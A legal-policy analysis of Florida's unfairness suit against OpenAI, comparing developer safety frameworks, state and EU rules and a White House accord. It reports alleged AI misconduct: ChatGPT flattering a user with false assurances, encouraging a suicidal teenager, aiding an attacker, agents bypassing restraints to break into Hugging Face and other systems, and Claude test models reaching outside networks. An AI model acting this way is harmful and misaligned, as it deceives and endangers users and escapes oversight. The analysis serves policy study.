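The main unfairness count relies on two definitions. One comes from a 2014 decision by a Florida appeals court and has the three elements of the federal test. The other comes from a 2003 decision by the state's supreme court, but it is much older and close to the cigarette rule of 1964. Under it, a practice is unfair if it offends public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". Florida could therefore argue that OpenAI should lose even if ChatGPT's benefits outweigh its harms. Florida's statute requires judges to give great weight to how the FTC and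 federal courts interpret Section 5, which favours the three elements. Still, a developer that passes the federal test can't be sure of passing every state's.

In the other unfairness count, Florida alleges that OpenAI collects personal information from children under 13 without their parents' consent, which would violate the federal children's privacy law. Under Florida's act, a breach of certain other consumer laws is also a breach of the act, so this count may succeed without the court weighing the harm against the benefits.

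### What injuries does Florida allege?

The most serious of the alleged harms are deaths. In 2025 a student at Florida State University killed two people and injured six. Florida alleges that he asked ChatGPT how many people he would need to kill to become notorious and when the student union was busiest, and that minutes before the attack it explained how to operate his gun. Florida also alleges that ChatGPT helped a man plot the deaths of two University of South Florida graduate students in 2026. Other examples come from outside the state. Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, died after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine a herbal supplement with an anti-anxiety drug. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide after long conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him and discouraged him from leaving a sign that someone might have noticed.

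A death is clearly a substantial injury, but it is harder to show that ChatGPT caused it, and the strength of the evidence varies a good deal. Opening hours and handgun instructions are easy to find elsewhere, so the shooter may have needed little help. The allegations about Raine make a stronger case for causation, because they describe a product that made his rescue less likely. But Florida takes them from his family's lawsuit, and much of its other evidence comes from newspaper reports and other private suits.

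Florida also relies on published research, some of which supports its case less than the state assumes. In one study, people who used AI to diagnose themselves were wrong as often as people who didn't use it. This suggests that the AI didn't help them much, but not that it left them worse off, unless they would otherwise have seen a doctor. In a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, but lonely people may talk to it more. Several of the studies on teenagers covered chatbots in general or companion apps, so they can't show how much harm ChatGPT did.

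The financial losses are smaller but better documented. Courts fined one lawyer in California $10,000 and another in New York $5,000 after they filed documents containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. A Florida lawyer had to pay $1,000 and stop work on his case.

### Could people have avoided them?

Each time Florida addresses avoidability, it gives much the same reason, that OpenAI makes "no effort to make the public aware" of the dangers. But the people who were shot could not have protected themselves however many warnings OpenAI had shown its users, just as the victims in *Neovi* could not stop strangers from typing in their account numbers. Florida's argument would be stronger if it said this directly.

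The claim of "no effort" is also overstated. Florida itself quotes a 2023 technical report in which OpenAI acknowledged that its model might give advice on committing crimes. Hardly any consumers read technical reports, so that disclosure would not defeat Florida's case, but OpenAI's lawyers will mention it. The fined lawyers have the weakest case because they could have looked up the citations before filing them, though their clients may not have had that chance.

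Florida's case is stronger on children. It alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, but they work only if the child's account is linked to a parent's, which is optional. Even when accounts are linked, Florida alleges, parents receive alerts only in "limited situations" and cannot ask to see what information their child has provided.

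The case of Allan Brooks, an adult who had not finished high school, bears on whether users can reasonably avoid the harm. Brooks spent weeks discussing mathematics with ChatGPT and came to believe that he had broken modern cryptography. He upgraded to a paid subscription on its advice. He repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real or only role-play, and ChatGPT's replies assured him that it was real. A former OpenAI safety researcher examined the logs and found that 86 percent of ChatGPT's messages agreed with Brooks and 91 percent flattered him. A layman cannot be expected to do much more at no cost than ask whether the product's answers are true. If the account is accurate, Brooks took this sensible precaution, and it failed because the product gave him false assurances.

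### The whole product or the missing safeguards?

Florida's argument is weakest on benefits. The state repeatedly asserts that the harms of using ChatGPT outweigh any benefit, but it never estimates the benefit. It mentions advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, but only to argue that OpenAI oversells the product. It also says that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. OpenAI could reply that those users presumably get something from it, and that a fair comparison would have to include their benefits. Commissioner Wright wanted this kind of comparison in the Apple case, and under it even serious injuries to a small number of people might not be enough to show unfairness.

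Florida's complaint also lists ten specific practices, which helps its case because many of them are missing safeguards. The practices include failing to verify users' ages, offering features that encourage compulsive use, making information about self-harm and mass murder readily available, and releasing the product without adequate safety testing. Where the practice is a missing safeguard, the benefits of ChatGPT as a whole are mostly irrelevant under the rule drawn earlier from Commissioner Ohlhausen's statement, because OpenAI could add the safeguard and keep the product.

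Some of these changes would burden users more than others. An age check would take adults some time, require them to give up some privacy, and shut out people without suitable identification. Removing suggestions that prolong a conversation would be less of a burden, although follow-up questions are sometimes useful. Violence is the hardest case, because new gun owners have good reasons to ask how a pistol works, and students ask when a building is busy. The combination of questions should have caused alarm, so a monitor that considers a whole conversation would burden honest users much less than a filter that blocks every question about guns. The monitor's usefulness would depend on how many dangerous conversations it caught and how often it raised a false alarm.

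Florida offers none of these comparisons. In its defective design claim, it argues that OpenAI could have built ChatGPT "without the harm-causing features", which is too vague for an engineer to follow. Its request for a permanent order against the practices "set forth above" is also too vague, like the order that the Eleventh Circuit threw out in *LabMD*. Its request about children's data is much more precise, with five steps that include written notice, verifiable parental consent and a way for parents to review what OpenAI has collected.

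### The launch of GPT-4o

Part of Florida's case directly concerns a release decision. Florida alleges that in early 2024 OpenAI learned that Google was about to release a new model, and moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before Google's. This allegedly left one week for tests that should have taken months, and Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who asked for more time. One employee later said the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and OpenAI's preparedness team acknowledged that the testing had been "squeezed". Florida says that Raine, Nelson and Brooks all used GPT-4o.

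These facts, if proved, would make OpenAI look careless. Consumers gain very little from getting a model a few weeks sooner, and that would do little to offset injuries that better testing would have prevented. But Florida would still have to show that better testing would have prevented injuries. The preparedness team looks for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons, and might have spent months testing GPT-4o without discovering what it would do over weeks of conversation with a distressed teenager. A developer should therefore ask whether its tests were long enough and whether they could detect the injury it is worried about.

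Under *Orkin*, a practice can be unfair whatever the company intended, so Altman's motives matter less than Florida's many pages on his character suggest. His knowledge does affect the penalty, because Florida can collect up to $10,000 for each violation that a defendant knew, or should have known, was unfair or deceptive.

### The request to stop new models

The parties spent the summer arguing about which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, where it was assigned to Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The company argued that the claims raised questions of federal law because they refer to the children's privacy statute. In September the federal court sent the case back to state court for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI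 Back To State Court* (2026). The ruling did not address whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply before any trial. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that Uthmeier wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails. He also wants it to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT and to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. In the motion, he also objects to ChatGPT's use of first-person language.

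Uthmeier argues that OpenAI has in effect agreed to this. The motion notes that the company's leaders have publicly supported limits on AI, and says they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had recently paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. But a company may sincerely want a rule that binds the whole industry and still object to an order that binds only itself.

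The request goes well beyond the June complaint, which was mostly about conversations with ChatGPT and did not ask the court to stop OpenAI from building models. It also fits the unfairness test badly. Florida's act applies to "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing a good or service. OpenAI does none of these things merely by training a model in its own data centre. The court would also have to weigh the benefits of models that don't exist yet, some of which may be safer than the ones Floridians are using now.

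Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the suit and the motion as "under deliberation" in November.

### Hugging Face and the agents

Florida's motion for the injunction shifts the focus from conversations to AI agents. Its main example is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Stan reports that the motion also cites attempted hacks of US government websites, an agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal, and an attack on RubyGems, which distributes code for the Ruby programming language. According to Walker and Lotz, OpenAI has acknowledged that its models bypassed safety restraints in several of the incidents in the motion.

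These incidents are in some ways simpler than the shootings under the unfairness test. There is no criminal customer to blame, and if OpenAI was running the agent itself, it is in much the same position as Rite Aid, which was responsible for what happened when its own staff used face recognition. Hugging Face and its users also had little chance to avoid the intrusion, since they had not agreed to let OpenAI's agent near their systems and could not have known it was coming. OpenAI might answer that anyone who runs a website open to the internet has to expect intruders and defend against them. That would be a fair point if the agent got in through a hole that any competent administrator would have closed, but much less persuasive if it found a flaw that nobody knew about.

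Injury is less certain. A company that suffers a break-in has to pay people to investigate and repair it, and may lose data. The court in *Neovi* counted Goldman Sachs among the victims of Qchex, so a business can be an injured party too. But the motion also relies on press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, and Walker and Lotz note that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. The number of incidents suggests that safeguards fail alarmingly often, but it is little evidence of how much damage followed, and the unfairness test requires actual or likely damage.

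The incidents also complicate the choice among release options, because keeping a model in-house protects the public from dangerous customers but not from the model itself if it can reach the internet. A developer therefore has to apply the test to its own use of a model as well as to its customers' use.

Like Florida, Alabama has treated these incidents as a consumer-protection matter. In August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) used investigative powers under the state's consumer-protection law to subpoena OpenAI, apparently over the Hugging Face intrusion. A subpoena requires a company to produce records but does not accuse it of anything.

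### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the attorneys general allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

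Arizona's lawsuit alleges much the same injuries as Florida's but emphasizes what OpenAI told the public. The Arizona Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, presents the case as one about deception over ChatGPT's safety. Deception is easier to prove than unfairness, because the states don't have to show that ChatGPT does more harm than good.

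The choice of claim also affects what a state can achieve. If OpenAI loses on deception, it could comply by withdrawing its statements about safety and leaving ChatGPT as it is. Only an unfairness claim requires the court to consider whether OpenAI should have sold the product in that form, which is the question a developer faces before a release. Deception suits can also discourage developers from describing their safety work, because a company that makes no promises is harder to sue for deception. But they do give developers a good reason to check that their public statements match their test results.

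States have had more success with this approach than the FTC has with unfairness. The Meta settlement in August changed the product for everyone under 18, even though the trial that preceded it was mainly about what the company had hidden.

### The FTC's investigation and "suppression of accuracy"

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, five days after Ferguson dismissed talk of "rogue" agents. In October it demanded documents. The FTC can close an investigation without bringing a case, so this one does not show that it thinks anyone has broken the law. If the agency brings an unfairness case, the documents could supply much of what Florida lacks, such as records of what the agents did, what the developers knew, and which precautions they considered and rejected.

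In July 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" by AI models. The proposal responds to President Trump's December 2025 order, which asked the agency to explain when state laws that require AI companies to alter truthful outputs conflict with the federal ban on deception. It therefore concerns deception rather than unfairness, but it matters to any developer that restricts a capability.

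Suppose a developer worried about biological weapons doesn't want its model to help with certain laboratory methods. The model could decline to answer, which misleads nobody, or give a deliberately poor answer that looks like its best effort. Under ordinary deception law, a scientist who relied on that poor answer could complain that the developer had misled her about something that mattered to her work. The developer might reply that the restriction prevents a catastrophe, but deception law has no equivalent of the unfairness test's third element, under which that benefit could be weighed. A restriction could therefore pass the unfairness test easily and still be unlawful because the developer concealed it.

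Developers have a reason to hide restrictions, since an attacker who sees a refusal knows to try different wording. They can address most of this concern by disclosing the restriction in general terms, without publishing the details of the filter. If they announced that the model limits its help in certain areas of biology and may give incomplete answers there, honest scientists would be warned and attackers would learn very little. Unless the final policy statement clearly protects safety restrictions, developers who hide them will face a legal risk that they could largely avoid through disclosure.

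### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI's public replies have been conciliatory and general. In June a spokesperson told PYMNTS (*Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as Criminal Probe Continues*) that the company was "committed to getting this right" and believed that minors need significant protection. In September another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

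OpenAI's legal arguments are clearer in the private lawsuits over the Florida State shooting. It has asked a federal court to dismiss three of those suits, arguing that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The second argument would help against Florida's claims for defective design but not against the unfairness counts, because the state's act also covers services.

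The argument about criminals is stronger. The court in *Neovi* rejected a similar defence, but the fraudsters in that case needed Qchex to produce their checks, whereas the shooter did not need ChatGPT to fire a gun. Florida would have to show that ChatGPT's answers made the attack more likely or more deadly, or that a proper safeguard would have led someone to intervene. The second seems easier to prove, since OpenAI could have monitored the conversations on its own systems.

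OpenAI also has a free-speech defence. The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish people for what they publish, and courts have often applied it to private lawsuits too. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who fell seriously ill after using its encyclopedia to identify mushrooms. But in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant criminals to use the book. ChatGPT falls somewhere between the two. Nobody alleges that OpenAI wanted to help murderers, but unlike an encyclopedia, which gives every reader the same text, ChatGPT writes an answer for one person, whose earlier questions may have revealed a plan.

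The widow of one of the men killed at Florida State argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her argument has some support from a case about a teenager who died after using Character.AI. In May 2025, the federal judge in Orlando hearing that case said she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

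Even if courts decide that ChatGPT's output is speech, the defence would not protect everything that Florida objects to. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements, and rules on testing or children's data don't dictate what a model may say. The injunction is more vulnerable, because an order against first-person language would regulate ChatGPT's choice of words, and a ban on all minors would cut teenagers off from a great deal of harmless information. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a much narrower restriction, a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The First Amendment restrains the government, so OpenAI remains free to restrict its own model.

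### Should a court decide which models to build?

Another objection to the injunction is that a state trial court is the wrong body to decide whether a company may develop a new model. The judge would hear from two sets of paid experts and would have to decide which guardrails were good enough and who was independent enough to check them. The order would affect users far outside Florida, none of whom would be represented. OpenAI's competitors could carry on as before, so the public might lose some competition without becoming much safer. The FTC showed more restraint over aerosol propellants, which it left to expert bodies.

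The objection is weaker when no expert body has the power to act. Courts have always been able to stop a business from endangering the public, and they don't need to understand every detail of a technology to require a particular precaution, such as verifying accounts in *Neovi*. But that court had a six-year record of fraud and a well-understood remedy, whereas Florida is asking for control over models that nobody has used yet.

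A narrower request would have a better chance. Florida could ask the court to bar OpenAI from offering a new model to Floridians until it completes specified tests and safeguards. Offering a model to the public is plainly trade or commerce, and the judge could compare the cost of each safeguard with the injuries it would prevent.

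## How do developers decide on releases now?

Developers already set conditions for their own releases. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework built on capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which the company's policy calls for specified safeguards. These frameworks overlap somewhat with the unfairness test, but they address much larger harms. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The fraud after Wyndham's breaches came to about $10.6 million, and the deaths in Florida's complaint against OpenAI total far fewer than thousands.

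### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. It has four thresholds, none of them specifically for hacking. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that could replace the few specialists able to design new ones, which might do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A third covers models that companies trust with sensitive work and that could sabotage it in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. The last covers models that could do the work of Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

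Crossing a threshold used to have firmer consequences. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with two lists of safety measures. It expects to take the measures on the first list whatever its rivals do. For the basic weapons threshold, these include filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. The second list contains stronger measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" on its own.

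Anthropic puts the evidence for a release into a risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report describes the company's tests and safeguards and estimates the risk that remains. A launch does not need a new report, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the report is adequate and what to do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors.

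A report needs outside review only if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge the risk. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements.

Anthropic comes closer than the other two companies to the third element of the unfairness test. It aims to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs" for the world at large, and it must explain in each report whether the benefits justify the risks. But it doesn't say how to compare them. It could weigh the full value of Claude, its AI model, against the risk of leaving out one filter, which is the mistake Commissioner Ohlhausen objected to in the Apple case.

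Developers may also count benefits that Section 5(n) would not, since the unfairness test counts only benefits to consumers or competition. When Anthropic justifies a release by the risks its rivals already create, it must consider the benefits of staying at the frontier, including its ability to do safety research and influence policy. These may benefit the public, but a company that counts its own influence as a benefit will find it easier to approve its own products.

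### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during its development. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

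An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, then makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

The news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. Irreversibility resembles the FTC's avoidability criterion, because consumers can reasonably avoid a harm if they can undo it afterwards at reasonable cost. But OpenAI considers whether anyone could repair the damage, whereas the FTC considers whether the victims could.

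In 2025 OpenAI used these criteria to remove persuasion from the framework. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's reasoning "entirely unpersuasive" and noted that the earlier version had a Critical threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The decision was consistent with the framework's purpose, but the harms that Florida alleges resulted from months of flattery and emotional attachment now fall outside OpenAI's main procedure for dangerous capabilities, so the company has to catch them another way.

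A decision from August 2026 shows how a threshold changes the burden of proof. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI treated this uncertainty as a reason for caution, whereas the FTC would have needed evidence that Astra was likely to injure people.

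### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3 of its framework, from September 2025, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and models that might undermine human control. This version also added harmful manipulation, a few months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. Google is concerned with models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause harm on a severe scale.

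Google tests for early signs that a model is approaching one of these levels. If the model reaches a misuse level, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The case considers the likelihood and consequences of misuse. An internal governance body must find the case adequate before the model's general release.

When Google DeepMind introduced the framework in 2024, it acknowledged that safeguards can slow innovation and reduce access to useful capabilities. It called for balancing safeguards against innovation and access, but did not say how.

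### The frameworks beside the test

| | Unfairness test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Substantial injury to consumers | Catastrophe from weapons, sabotage or automated research | Thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harm from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research or loss of control |
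| Could victims avoid it? | The FTC must show they could not | No such question | Only whether anyone could repair the harm | No such question |
| Benefits | Weighed against the injury | Each report explains whether they justify the risk | No stated method | No stated method |
| Evidence | The FTC proves all three elements | Risk report | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Safety case |
| Who decides | Commissioners and judges | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | Internal governance body |
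| Effect of a rival's release | Not a defence in *Neovi* | Can help justify a release | Can lower required safeguards | Could affect adoption, in an earlier version |

Leaving out avoidability makes little difference for biological weapons, since hardly anyone can reasonably protect themselves from a pandemic, but it makes much more difference for hacking. Suppose a new model is equally good at finding and exploiting flaws in a web browser that updates itself within days and in hospital equipment software that engineers have to update by hand over several months. A developer using only a capability threshold would treat the two alike. A developer that also considered avoidability would worry more about the hospitals, and might delay the release or filter requests involving the hospital software until engineers had installed the updates.

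Weighing benefits would mostly affect the choice of safeguards. A filter that stops nearly all attempts to make a weapon may satisfy a rule to minimise risk even if it also refuses a fifth of ordinary questions from biologists. Under the unfairness test, those refusals count against the filter, and a developer that took them seriously would look for a more precise one. Anthropic's exemptions for trusted users reduce these refusals, but its policy does not require it to compare filters.

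There is a good argument for leaving benefits out. When the possible harm is millions of deaths, a company with revenue at stake shouldn't be able to offset it with a forecast of faster drug discovery. A fixed limit makes that harder, but the frameworks don't quite set one. Terms such as "sufficiently minimize" still require someone to decide how much risk is tolerable, and the benefits of releasing the model will probably influence that decision whether or not anyone writes them down.

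### What happens when a rival releases first?

All three companies have allowed for the possibility that a competitor will release a dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic allows itself to argue that its own models add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it does, it must describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', acknowledge any significant absolute risk, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve it. Anthropic also promises to delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes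 it has a significant lead.

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

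The argument for such clauses is that a careful company can achieve very little by stopping alone. If it did, Anthropic writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose the chance to do useful research. This argument is the legitimate use of marginal risk described earlier.

But every developer can make the same argument about the others. Suppose three companies each have a model that would let criminals do $1 billion of damage, and the criminals need only one. If each company expects the other two to release, each can honestly estimate that its own release adds no damage. All three release, and the public loses $1 billion that none of the companies counted. A developer should therefore not rely on a rival's release until it has happened. OpenAI's clause requires this, whereas Anthropic's policy also considers competitors' future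 models.

OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than the rival also helps, because two companies cannot keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other if each has to remain the safer one. The rule would help much less against a rival that publishes a model's weights with no safeguards, since almost any filter would satisfy it. OpenAI would then have to rely on its judgement that the change adds no meaningful risk.

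The choice of baseline can also hide risk. If developers compare each new model only with the last one, small increases in danger can add up to a large one without any of them looking serious. OpenAI partly avoids this by measuring a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. In its threshold for new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing a model with a world that had only the best models of 2023. These fixed dates stop the thresholds from moving each time a competitor releases a model.

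### What California, New York and the European Union require

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The definition therefore seems to exclude a hack in which a criminal directs the model through each step, although *Neovi* addressed that kind of misuse.

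SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews them when it decides to deploy a model. But the law does not set a level of risk at which the developer must hold a model back, and it doesn't mention weighing benefits.

SB 53 also contains a stricter version of marginal risk than the companies' clauses. It excludes information that people could already find in similar form, but only "from a source other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model). Information available in a library book is therefore excluded, while information available only from a rival's chatbot still counts.

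New York nearly adopted a release test. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The word "unreasonable" would have left room for the kind of balancing judges do in negligence cases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it to drop the prohibition and bring it close to California's law. The amended law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027.

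The strongest rule is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to proceed with a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". They must define in advance which risks they will accept, include a safety margin for uncertainty, and restrict, withhold or withdraw the model if the risks are not acceptable. The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it has to justify its decision to the European Commission's AI Office.

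The Code limits the risk a developer may accept rather than comparing risk with benefits. It also requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which OpenAI left out of its own framework. OpenAI signed the Code, so it still has to consider manipulation for the European market.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after Florida asked for its injunction against OpenAI, leaders of six companies went to the White House to sign a promise to control themselves. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

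- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, including whether it hacks into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator; and
- a committee of independent directors who receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes what is wrong.

The accord covers who checks the safeguards and leaves each company to decide how much risk to accept. It still addresses a weakness of the company frameworks, in which executives make the final decision on products that earn them money. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would find it harder to ignore an independent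 committee that received such warnings directly.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements, although the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it was only "a start". Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, was harsher, saying that self-regulation by big technology companies has been "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

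### What could make a broken promise enforceable?

The FTC's power over deception is the obvious answer. Ruberry (2026) reports in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the agency announced its investigation of AI companies one day after the signing. Brinsa (2026) argues in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that the investigation could turn voluntary safety statements into evidence.

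For a deception claim, the promise would have to matter to customers. A subscriber who wants help with spreadsheets probably never reads a policy on biological weapons, and might not care if the company broke it. A hospital that chose a model because its developer promised outside audits would have a better complaint. In Brinsa's main example, Anthropic wrote instructions for a set of tests telling Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online, and three Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic gave those false instructions to a model, not to customers. If it had assured customers that its tests were isolated, the FTC would have a much stronger case.

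The wording of the promises also makes them hard to enforce. Anthropic describes the safety goals in its published roadmap as "not hard commitments". If its practices depart from a risk report, it can keep its promise by reporting the change. The accord mostly describes what companies "should" do.

SB 53 deals with part of this problem. It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so they can't escape liability by saying nothing. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days, so the law is better at making weakened commitments public than at preventing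 them. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Investors may be the most demanding audience for developers' safety claims. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Once a company's shares trade publicly, investors can sue over misleading statements that affected the share price. A false claim about safeguards could easily matter to an investor even if no consumer noticed it.

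### Fable and Mythos: one model in two versions

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Anthropic thus used two of the four release options at once, and applied them to particular capabilities rather than the whole model.

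This fits the first and third elements of the unfairness test well. Fable's safeguards are meant to prevent attacks and weapons, which plainly cause substantial injury. Those safeguards would most hinder professionals who repair software or study disease, and Mythos is for them. Most other customers lose little when a model refuses to write code to attack a power station.

Some honest people are still disadvantaged. An independent researcher who looks for software flaws may not belong to an organisation that qualifies, and a start-up may wait longer for approval than an established security firm. The third element of the unfairness test covers benefits to competition, so Anthropic should count these losses. It could reduce them by accepting individuals with a record of responsibly reporting flaws.

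Asking whether people could reasonably avoid the harm would have helped Anthropic decide how much to restrict. The company separates customers by who they are, but the danger also depends on how quickly potential victims can defend themselves. As engineers fix the flaws that a model can find, Anthropic could move some capabilities from Mythos to Fable.

The cybersecurity half of the decision also shows how much discretion the company has outside its published thresholds. The Responsible Scaling Policy provides for trusted users and filters in biology but has no threshold for hacking. The unfairness test could be most useful for decisions like this, where a developer has no rule of its own.

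### The pause on general release

Three weeks later, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Amodei announced the pause in an essay. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. Anthropic had already clarified in April that it could pause whenever it thought fit, even if its policy did not require it. Anthropic (2026) called this a change of wording rather than substance.

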